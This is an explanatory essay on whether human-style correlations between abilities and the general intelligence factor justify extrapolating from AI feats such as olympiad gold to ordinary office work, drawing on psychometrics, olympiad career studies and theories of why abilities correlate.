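# Assuming a human-like general ability factor when extrapolating from AI feats

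## The inference from one impressive feat to broad ability

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six hard problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students, which was enough for a gold medal. A person who can do that can almost certainly also check invoices, keep a calendar or answer a customer's complaint. Forecasters who therefore expect the AI systems to do office work soon are assuming that abilities go together in machines as they do in people. This assumption can lead them to expect too much breadth after an impressive result and, before it, to think the result is further away than it is.

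Most of the systems at issue are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first tune these numbers on an enormous body of text until the model predicts well how a passage continues. They then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the numbers are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming because a program can check many of the answers. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A feat is a single impressive result by an AI system on a task that few people can do. An ordinary task is one that most healthy adults, or most workers in a common job, can do.

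Written out, the inference from the olympiad to the office has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system has solved olympiad problems.
2. People who can solve olympiad problems can nearly all do ordinary office work, or learn it quickly.
3. Abilities that go together in people also go together in AI systems.
4. Where a system has an ability but does not yet apply it to some job, its developers need little time to close the gap.
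5. Therefore AI systems will soon do ordinary office work.

The inference depends mostly on premise 3, that abilities that occur together in humans also occur together in machines. Hardly anyone states this premise, because nobody needs to when judging other people: every olympiad medallist before 2025 had a human brain, a childhood and some years of school.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been describing this inference for more than a decade. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) distinguishes performance, or success in a specific demonstration, from the wider competence that a person with the same success would have. Chess programs beat every human player, but they could not explain a move in general terms or teach a beginner except by playing against one. An image-labelling program could correctly report a baby with a stuffed toy,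 but unlike a person who gave that label, it could not tell where in the picture the baby was, recognise a collage of baby parts as a collage, or reach to the right place to pick the baby up.

*The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) describes this inference in general terms. People hear that a system has performed a task, think of what a person who performed it could do, and assume the system can do all of that too. Brooks later restated this as a law in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, adding that the resulting estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". The same essay says that language models cannot reason at all, a view now outdated by their results in mathematics, but the warning about breadth does not depend on that view. The warning covers only overestimates, although the same assumption also produces underestimates.

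### The reverse form

An early version of ChatGPT passed an MBA course exam but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". An observer who starts from the miscount may reason that people who cannot count letters do not win olympiad medals, so the system must be a long way from winning one and will first have to become competent at ordinary tasks.

Careful people make milder versions of the argument. Just after the 2025 olympiad, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." One reason was that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt also thought that many of the obstacles keeping AI out of many jobs, such as long-term planning, consistency and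 a lack of training data, stood in the way of autonomous research, but allowed that some or all of them might be overcome soon. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI came sixteen months later, in November 2026, when people still did most office work. This counts against the link Litt drew between research and jobs, but does not cleanly refute it, since AI systems had also become much better at long tasks in the meantime.

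In the online post *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the bettor wrote that if AI did not come close, it would mean superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was further away, even if language models were by then replacing many human jobs. This treats performance in one contest as stronger evidence of general ability than performance across a good deal of ordinary work.

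Both forms follow from the rule that any system that can do the feat can also do ordinary tasks. The rule implies that a system that can't do ordinary tasks can't yet do the feat, so nobody can consistently accept one form and reject the other. In an invented timetable, machines master olympiad problems in year 3 and office work in year 10. In year 0, a forecaster correctly judges that office work is ten years off, applies the rule, and predicts olympiad success in year 10 or later, which is at least seven years too late. The forecaster is surprised by the success in year 3. If they keep the rule, office work now seems imminent, which is seven years too early. The rule would have caused neither error if machines had mastered office work first.

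Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) formalize the assumption as the Ability Model in *Human Learning about AI*. Each agent has one unknown level of ability, and each task has a known difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that success on a harder task is stronger evidence of high ability, and that failure on an easier task is stronger evidence of low ability. Test designers have good reason to use models of this kind for people, but the model can mislead an observer who applies human difficulties to a machine. Solving an olympiad problem then counts as success on a very hard task, and miscounting the letters in a word counts as failure on a very easy one, so either result can greatly change the observer's estimate of the machine's ability. As Dreyfuss and Raux point out, the model also implies that agents rank in the same order on every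 task, so it can't describe a system that is better than a clerk at geometry but worse at invoices.

### Correlation, the general factor and loadings

In people, the pattern behind the rule can be measured as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1, the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. At 0 they have no straight-line relation, and below 0 high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations among six measures of pupils' performance. French and mathematics correlated at 0.67, and even music and mathematics at 0.51. All the correlations were positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it repeatedly since.

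The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that summarises those shared correlations, and a test's loading is its correlation with that factor. In Spearman's table, the loadings ran from about 0.65 for music to 0.96 for classics. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one dimension typically captures 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. He distinguishes this statistical summary from a psychological *g*, which would be a real capacity in the mind that causes the correlations. Many psychologists accept the statistical summary but doubt that such a capacity exists.

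A small example shows how loadings and correlations fit together. Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor and have nothing else in common. Put all the scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) of 1. A person's score is then the test's loading times the person's position on the factor, plus a remainder peculiar to that test. Since the remainders are unrelated, two tests correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

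- tests 1 and 2: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- tests 1 and 3: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- tests 2 and 3: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Researchers never observe the factor itself; they have only the three correlations. From these they can work back. Multiplying 0.56 by 0.48 brings in the loading of test 1 twice and the other two loadings once each, and dividing by 0.42 cancels the other two. What remains is the square of the loading of test 1:

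√(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8

Epidemiologists call the same idea the "method of triads". *Validity of self-reported sleep duration in the Cancer Prevention Study–3* applies it to a questionnaire, a diary and a sensor, all imperfect measures of how long people sleep. The method requires the errors in the three measures to be independent. If two tests share something besides the factor, such as a heavy dependence on fast reading, the calculation gives wrong loadings.

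A correlation between two tests allows predictions in both directions. The correlation between tests 1 and 3 is 0.48. If scores follow the bell curve, someone three standard deviations above average on test 1, a level that about one person in 740 reaches, will on average be 0.48 × 3 = 1.44 standard deviations above average on test 3, ahead of roughly nine people in ten. Among people two standard deviations below average on test 3, only about three in a million will reach that high level on test 1, a rate some 400 times lower than in the population at large. Even a correlation below 0.5 therefore supports strong inferences in both directions at the extremes. These inferences hold for the population in which the correlation was measured, which does not include AI systems.

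### Three separate claims

Someone who moves the argument over to machines has to suppose that AI has a general factor like the human one. That could mean any of three things:

- (a) Scores correlate across AI models. A model that beats another on one benchmark tends to beat it on the rest.
- (b) A model's levels, measured against people, are roughly even. If it matches the best hundredth of people at mathematics, it is not far off that at invoices.
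- (c) Raising one ability raises the others. Training that improves a model's mathematics also improves its handling of invoices.

Scores on two tasks can correlate strongly across models even when every model is good at one task and bad at the other, because correlation measures only how scores vary together from model to model. For example, three models might rank at the 70th, 90th and 99th percentiles of people in mathematics, and at the 2nd, 5th and 9th percentiles, respectively, in reading clocks. The models rank in the same order on both tasks, and their percentiles correlate at about 0.96, but all three read clocks worse than nine in ten people.

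Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, point out that *g* describes a population of test-takers and does not measure how broad any one of them is. They propose a separate standard for single agents, under which a fully general agent solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, whether that level is high or low. They illustrate it with two agents that have the same average score, 0.625, on 24 questions from four domains. One fails every question in one domain, easy or hard. The other generally does well on easy questions and drops off sharply as they get harder, so it counts as more general. Applying this standard requires a scale of difficulty. On a scale taken from people, a system that solves olympiad problems and fails at ordinary tasks is about as far from general as a capable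 system can be.

Correlated scores also don't show that training one ability improves others. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, contrasts two imaginary worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve performance on all of them at once. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark tables from the two worlds would look much alike. "Claudiness" refers to a small second pattern in the scores, in which Anthropic's Claude models stand out as strong at tasks that require a series of actions on a computer but less strong at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world.

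Carry-over between skills and even levels across them can also occur without each other. Training in mathematics might improve every other skill a little and still leave clock-reading far behind, because it started so low. With enough money, developers could train each skill separately and produce an even profile with no carry-over.

The forecasting inference needs (b) or (c). If levels are even, a model that wins an olympiad medal should already be able to do office work. If training carries over, the training that produced the medal has also improved the model's office skills, and more of it should improve them further. Correlation across models, claim (a), supports a more modest forecast. The model with the better mathematics score will probably do better at office work than the other model, but both may still be worse at it than a newly hired clerk.

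Most of the published evidence concerns (a), and that evidence is strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Epoch AI compared models' rankings across 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, which was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories as between those from the same category. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. All these analyses compare models only with each other, so they cannot show whether a model's abilities are at similar levels by human standards. None involved training a model in one subject and then testing it in another.

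The figures somewhat overstate the evidence even for (a). Krakauer notes that models, unlike people in a psychological study, come in a sequence, each built to improve on the last. Later models are generally better at everything than early ones, and that alone raises the correlations.

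## What exceptional mathematical skill predicts in people

Premise 2, that nearly all olympiad problem-solvers can do office work or learn it quickly, is almost certainly true. The correlation between abilities explains less of this than most people would think.

### How strongly abilities correlate

Psychologists almost always find that scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) used 62 tests and found that 1,847 of the 1,891 correlations were positive and 44 were negative.

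To measure how strong the pattern is, researchers often calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance. It usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, the range Krakauer reports. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites a similar range for the general factor, 41 to 64 percent. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which uses data from a large British health study, reports typical results. Its four tests correlated with each other at 0.30 to 0.41. The first component accounted for 55 percent of the variance and the general factor for 40 percent.

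The two percentages differ because a principal component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Suppose four tests all correlate with each other at 0.4. The general factor then accounts for 40 percent of the variance, but the first component accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.4) / 4 = 55 percent. If the four tests had nothing in common, a component would still account for 25 percent. The share also depends on which scores are analyzed. *Cognitive performance from childhood to old age and intergenerational correlations*, a Finnish study that included error counts and measures of strategy, reports a first component that accounted for only 18 percent.

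Any two abilities are therefore less closely connected than "half the variance" suggests. In the UK Biobank data, the highest correlation between two tests was 0.41, so a person's score on one test accounted for at most about a sixth (0.41 squared) of the variance in another.

### What olympiad scores predict

Very few people who take ordinary test batteries are at the level of an olympiad medallist, so Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, tracked olympiad contestants instead. They looked up the later doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics of all 4,710 people whose last International Mathematical Olympiad fell between 1981 and 2000. Contestants averaged 16 points out of a possible 42. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more publications, 4.3 percent more citations and a one-percentage-point higher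 chance of a doctorate in mathematics. Fully solving one more problem, worth seven points, was therefore associated with roughly a fifth more publications and a third more citations. Points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easier ones.

Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists who had a doctorate in mathematics with other people who had one. The medallists, especially gold medallists, published more and were cited more, even when compared with graduates of the ten leading departments. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely as a graduate of those departments to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Only roughly ten contestants, about 0.2 percent of the total, won a Fields Medal, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

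The prestige of a medal does not seem to explain these careers. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who narrowly won a better medal with those who just missed it, and found no difference in their later mathematical work, according to the blogger vEnhance (2018) in *A few shockingly linear graphs*. vEnhance adds that these contestants competed before online training became common, so recent scores may predict more or less than theirs did.

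Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, widened the study to medallists at the international olympiads in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology. About 1,000 students a year win such a medal, and they go on to win 10 percent of the most prestigious science prizes, at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities. Three in 100 IMO gold medallists win one. An earlier draft (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) gave lower figures, 5 percent of the prizes and one gold medallist in 56, but also broke the prizes down by field. Former IMO contestants had won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than physics or informatics contestants had won in any field. Chemistry contestants had won one prize and biology contestants none. Olympiad mathematics therefore predicts some success in neighbouring sciences, and does so better than some of those sciences' own olympiads.

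All these outcomes are scholarly. Agarwal and Gaule came closest to studying ordinary work when they searched online for the current jobs of 2,272 medallists. Of those from high-income countries, 26 percent worked in academic mathematics, 11 percent in other academic fields and 19 percent in industry, while most of the rest had no online profile. Medallists with higher IMO scores were more likely to work in academic mathematics, but about as likely to work in industry. These figures don't measure how well medallists did their jobs. Agarwal and Gaule describe the contestants' advantage as lying in "one very particular activity". The newsletter writer xquant, in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?*, concludes that most medallists go on to normal careers in academia, technology and finance, which at least fits premise 2. Nobody seems to have tested whether medallists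 can do everyday tasks such as keeping a calendar, presumably because nobody doubted that they could.

### Predicting one score from another

Where no one has followed the medallists, a forecaster has to work from the correlation, as in the earlier example of tests 1 and 3. With scores in standard deviations from the average, the rule is:

expected score on B = r × score on A

Since r is less than 1, the expected score on B is closer to average than the score on A. Individual scores scatter around the expected score, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) if the scores follow a bell curve.

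Take someone 4 standard deviations above average in mathematics, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches.

- If r = 0.5, the expected score on B is 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. The scatter is √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87, so an average score lies 2.0 / 0.87 = 2.3 units of scatter below the expected one. The chance of being below average on B is about 1 percent.
- If r = 0.3, the expected score is 1.2 and the scatter is 0.95. The chance of being below average on B is about 10 percent.

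If mathematical skill correlates at 0.3 with another ability, which is within the normal range for two mental tests, a one-in-32,000 mathematician would be expected to score 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on a test of the other. That is good but unremarkable, since about one person in nine does better.

### How well ability predicts job performance

Research on hiring comes closest to measuring ordinary competence. These studies mostly test general cognitive ability, not mathematics, and correlate the scores with supervisors' ratings of job performance. For two decades the standard estimate of this correlation was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31.

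As Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, the dispute is about a statistical correction. Employers don't hire at random, so the test scores of people in a job are usually less spread out than applicants' scores. The narrower spread lowers the correlation between test scores and job performance, and researchers adjust it upward to compensate. Researchers took the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants and later rated their work, in which the narrowing can be severe. But about 80 percent of the studies had tested people who already held the job. Employers had nearly always chosen these people by means other than the test, so Sackett and colleagues expect their scores to be only slightly less spread out than applicants' scores. Applying the large adjustment to these studies made the correlation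 too high.

Newer data show an even weaker correlation. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and finds a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. One proposed explanation is that there are fewer manufacturing jobs and more teamwork, so performance ratings now depend more on how people get on with colleagues.

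Other psychologists reject the lower figures. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett and colleagues assumed the narrowing was small when they could have looked it up. Most of the studies behind the 0.31 used a single test battery from the US employment service, and its manual lists the spread of scores in every sample. Hunter had compared those spreads with the one for the whole working population and found them much narrower. This objection bears directly on premise 2, because a forecaster is comparing medallists with people in general, whose ability varies more than that of people in one workplace. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new method "flawed and misleading" because it corrects the figures for some hiring methods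 and leaves others uncorrected, which mainly affects how hiring methods are ranked.

For someone 4 standard deviations up in general ability, the rule gives these results for each of the three estimates:

| Correlation with job performance | Expected performance, in standard deviations | Chance of below-average performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 0.31 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 0.22 | 0.9 | 18% |

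The percentages are rough, because the calculation extends a straight line far beyond the people most of these studies measured. They also probably overstate how well a mathematician would perform, because mathematical skill depends only partly on general ability. *It takes more than meta analysis to kill cognitive ability*, another reply to Sackett and colleagues, points out that ability predicts performance better in complex jobs, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for checking invoices.

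The other half of premise 2, that medallists could learn office work quickly, has better support. Sackett and colleagues accept that general ability very strongly predicts how well people do in training and education, though they note that nobody had yet rechecked the studies behind this finding for the same error.

Even the lowest of these correlations is compatible with premise 2. Supervisors rate people who already hold the job and can mostly do it, so a clerk with a below-average rating is usually slower or less careful than the others, and rarely unable to do the work.

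### Weaker correlations at the top, and savants

The correlations may also be weaker among the very able. Spearman suggested this in 1927, and psychologists now call it Spearman's law of diminishing returns. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* explains that people's different abilities tend to be less closely correlated at higher levels of general ability than at lower ones. Someone with a high overall score might have an excellent memory but only fairly good spatial skills.

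The evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns is mixed. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, pooled 408 studies published over a hundred years. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, the pooled result supported the law, but only a little more than half of the studies did so directly, and the effect does not seem to be strong. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance and variance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) found that two patterns researchers take as signs of the effect both depend on whether people with higher average scores also have more uneven scores. This dependence pushes the two signs in opposite directions, so data will seldom support the law unambiguously.

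If the law holds, a correlation measured in the general population is too high to use for medallists. In the worked example, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the chance of a below-average score from 1 percent to 10 percent.

Savants are a much more extreme exception to this pattern. A savant is a person with a serious developmental disability, often autism, who has one extraordinary skill, usually in memory, music, drawing, rapid arithmetic or naming the weekday of any date. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, memorised thousands of books but relied on his father for everyday tasks such as dressing. Savants are rare, and few have a skill that resembles writing olympiad proofs, so they hardly weaken premise 2 as a rule of thumb. But they show that a person can have an extraordinary mental skill without everyday competence.

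### The common floor

A mathematics medallist can read a clock or book a train because nearly every adult can. Nearly every healthy adult shares a common floor of abilities, such as seeing, remembering yesterday and handling objects. Most ordinary tasks need little more than these and some schooling.

The prediction rule can separate the effect of the floor from the effect of the correlation. The table below gives the chance that someone 4 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics can do each of three tasks. The figures for the share of adults who can do each task are invented.

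| Task | Share of all adults | Mathematician, r = 0 | Mathematician, r = 0.3 | Mathematician, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a clock | 99.4% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Check invoices better than the average adult | 50% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Write a publishable short story | 2.3% | 2.3% | 20% | 50% |

Even if mathematical skill were uncorrelated with the other task (r = 0), the mathematician could almost certainly read a clock. A correlation of 0.5 raises that chance by less than one percentage point. For the short story, the same correlation raises the chance from about one in 43 to one in two. In people, then, correlation matters most for predicting rare skills, while ordinary skills are predictable almost entirely because nearly everyone has them.

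Research on *g* provides little evidence about basic abilities that nearly all healthy adults have, because a correlation can be calculated only when scores differ. If everyone who takes a clock-reading test gets full marks, the standard deviation is zero, and the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by the standard deviation. Psychologists leave such tests out of batteries for healthy adults. So whatever makes other abilities correlate, the tables that established the positive manifold largely omit the abilities that a forecaster most takes for granted.

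The contest also requires some of these abilities. To win a medal, a human contestant has to do many ordinary tasks, such as getting through several rounds of selection at home, travelling abroad with a team, turning up on time on two consecutive days, and reading problems and writing out proofs for four and a half hours each day.

The everyday inference from a medal to office work thus relies on the correlation between abilities and on the basic competence that people share. An AI system is guaranteed neither. The correlations come from studies of people, and the shared competence comes from having a human body and brain and growing up among other people. A language model has no hands, and unless its developers give it some form of memory, it starts each conversation with no record of the last one. Giving up the idea of a general factor in machines is therefore not enough to correct the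 forecast. When a correlation between human abilities is zero, the best guess for a medallist's other skills is the human average, which is the level of a competent adult. A machine has no such average to fall back on, so any estimate of its level at an ordinary task has to come from evidence about that task.

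## Why human abilities correlate, and which causes apply to AI

Psychologists still disagree about why abilities correlate in people. The causes matter for AI because the correlation may not appear in machines that share none of them. They also determine whether improving one ability improves the others. If one capacity lies behind every test score, raising it raises all the scores. But other causes can produce the same correlations even if improving one ability does little or nothing for the rest. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) suggests that several causes may operate at once.

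### A single underlying capacity

Charles Spearman thought that performance on every mental test depends on one common capacity and on an ability specific to that test. People with more of the common capacity would therefore tend to do better on all the tests. He later described this capacity as a kind of mental energy.

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, studied 24 children at a village school. He measured how finely they could tell apart pitches, lights and weights, and compared the results with three people's gradings of their intelligence. All nine correlations between a sense and a grading were positive, with an average of 0.38. Imprecise measurement makes a correlation look weaker than it is. To correct for this, Spearman used the average correlation among the gradings, 0.55, and among the senses, 0.25:

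0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.0

Spearman concluded that what the three senses had in common was also what the gradings had in common. With so few children, the correction is sensitive to small errors. If the senses had correlated with one another at 0.35, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87. Spearman also allowed for more than one cause, writing of a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

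Nobody has since identified the capacity behind the general factor. Researchers have proposed mental processing speed, brain size and working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. All three are related to test scores, but van der Maas and colleagues note that a century of research has produced no consensus on the origin of *g*.

The closest counterpart in AI is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers with more compute can train larger models on more text, and these models are usually better at most things that can be learned from text. But compute is an input to training, so it resembles years of schooling more than mental energy. It also raises many abilities together only if developers spread it across many subjects. If they use the extra compute on mathematics problems, the model may improve at little besides mathematics.

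### Overlapping elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even when no single capacity exists. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small, independent elements. Each test draws on some of them, and two tests correlate because they share elements.

Three tests and three elements are enough to show this:

- test 1 uses elements A and B
- test 2 uses elements B and C
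- test 3 uses elements A and C

Suppose the elements vary independently and equally from person to person, and each test score is the sum of that test's two elements. The correlation between two tests is then the number of elements they share, divided by the square root of the product of the number of elements in each. Each pair of tests shares one element, so each correlation is 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5.

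No element is common to all three tests, but applying the method of triads to these correlations still gives each test a loading of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5) = 0.71 on a general factor. A psychologist who saw only the scores could easily mistake that factor for a real capacity.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, did this on a larger scale with dice. Each of his ten "tests" was the total of a set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 towards two to five. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so the correlation between the two tests was 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.244.

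Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys. They then applied Spearman's check for a general factor, in which a value near 1 counted as proof, and got an average of 1.04. Thomson had picked an arrangement of dice that would pass, but he pointed out that many others would too. He concluded only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish general ability from overlap, and did not claim that general ability was a fiction.

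The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to sampling theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although they should draw on few elements. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although the tasks are plainly related. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and leaves the others intact. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these findings are robust. They also consider some overlap inevitable, because it seems impossible to construct a test that measures only one thing.

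Overlap of this kind surely exists in AI. Nearly every text benchmark requires a model to understand written questions, follow instructions and answer in the right format, so a model that does these things better will tend to score higher on all of them. An olympiad problem and an office job overlap less. If each drew on 20 elements and they shared four, their scores would correlate at only 4/20, or 0.2. A model might also lack some of the job's 16 other elements altogether.

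Developers also train their models on many of the same web pages, books and computer programs, so the training text covers the same subjects in roughly similar proportions. A model that learns more from this text learns more about most of those subjects. Models therefore tend to differ more in how much they have learned overall than in which subjects they have learned. They also share gaps, because people rarely write down some kinds of knowledge, such as how a particular office settles a disputed bill.

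### Abilities that help one another grow

In Thomson's theory the correlations come from the tests, and would disappear if psychologists could measure each element separately. Mutualism instead attributes them to childhood development. A larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, for example, and better reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, expressed this idea in an equation adapted from ecology, where similar equations describe species that help each other to thrive:

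dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The sum Σ runs over all the other abilities j. The symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is a person's current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level at which the ability would stop growing without help. It depends on resources such as the size and speed of the brain systems involved.
- Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. In the basic model it is the same for everyone.

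The first term describes growth without help, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at Kᵢ. The second term adds the help from other abilities, which is greater when those abilities are more developed. Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

An adult's level of each ability is therefore what the ability would have reached alone, plus the help it gets from the others.

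Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They set every M to 0.05 and drew the K values independently, so a person's K for memory carried no information about their K for vocabulary. For these settings, the 16 equations have the solution:

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 K values) / 1.05

The same sum appears in all 16 of a person's abilities, so the abilities correlate. If each K has a variance of 1, the part in brackets has a variance of 1.2² + 15 × 0.2² = 2.04. The covariance between two abilities, before dividing by 1.05, is 2 × 1.2 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.2² = 1.04. The correlation is therefore 1.04 / 2.04 = 0.51, and the simulated correlations were close to 0.5. A factor analysis of the simulated scores found a single general factor.

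This factor does not correspond to any one cause. One simulated person may score well because of high K values for memory and another because of high K values for language. The result also held when the M values varied so much that about a fifth were negative, meaning that one ability hindered another.

In a second simulation, van der Maas and colleagues removed the help between abilities and made the K values themselves correlate at 0.5, as a single underlying capacity might. The correlations between abilities looked much the same as before. But with mutualism, raising K for one ability alone makes every other ability rise by a sixth as much as that one (0.2 / 1.2), whereas without it the others don't rise at all. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore occur with modest carry-over between skills or with none.

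The best evidence for mutualism comes from studies that follow children over time. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, used tests of 227 children at about ages six, seven and eight. Children with larger vocabularies went on to improve more in reasoning, and children who reasoned better went on to gain more vocabulary. A model in which each ability helps the other grow fitted the data better than one with a single general factor. To check this comparison, Kievit and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets in which a general factor was the cause, and their method correctly identified it in 999 of them. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* reports similar links between the ages of 7 and 13.

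These studies cover only two abilities. They also involved no experiment, so something else, such as a good school, could have contributed to growth in both. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that the general factor is stable from age three, whereas mutualism should strengthen it throughout childhood. In a 2017 review, van der Maas and colleagues cite a published rebuttal. They also accept that transfer between abilities is often weak and limited to related ones, but note that weak links are enough for the model.

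Something like mutualism could happen in a language model. Training on many subjects adjusts the same numbers, so learning to follow an argument in one subject may make another subject easier to learn. The adjustments could also interfere with each other, which would correspond to negative values of M. Researchers can find out by training a model on one skill and testing it on another, since correlations between finished models cannot settle the question.

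### An executive bottleneck

Thomson never identified his elements. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed candidates in 2016 in their process overlap theory. The most important are executive processes, which control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction. Most mental tests require some of these processes, whether the content is verbal, numerical or spatial. Each test uses a different selection, and no single process is necessary for every question.

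Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, explain that strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another. Solving a puzzle may require both executive and spatial processes to succeed. If a person's executive processes succeed with probability 0.5 and their spatial processes with probability 0.9, their chance of solving the puzzle is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 0.5. Weak executive processes therefore limit performance on many different tests, which makes the scores correlate.

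Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people did worse at pattern puzzles when the experimenters kept their executive processes busy, but not when the experimenters burdened their short-term storage of sounds or images.

The main difficulty for process-overlap theory has been finding its executive processes in differences between people. In *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021) analysed data from 237 young adults who had taken four reasoning tests and twelve tests of executive processes. The executive tests measured how well people ignored distractions, switched between tasks and cleared outdated information from memory. After separating these skills from general speed, they found only small and inconsistent correlations with reasoning,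 none stronger than 0.22. General speed was more closely related to reasoning, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.36, and faster people tended to score higher. The tests may be partly to blame. Conway and colleagues point out that many classic attention tasks, which psychologists designed for experiments, measure differences between people poorly. They also admit that the theory had treated the executive system as a black box.

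AI systems can have bottlenecks too, though not necessarily the same ones. A system that loses track of its instructions will fail at long jobs in any subject. One that misreads scanned pages will make mistakes with scanned invoices, no matter how good its arithmetic is. An olympiad problem is a short, complete text, so it may not expose either weakness.

### Genes and environment

Genes could make abilities correlate if the same genetic differences affect many of them. *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) tested this with data from seven tests in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Between about 11,000 and 332,000 people took each test. All the correlations between scores were positive, with a mean of 0.232, and the first principal component accounted for 35.8 percent of the variance.

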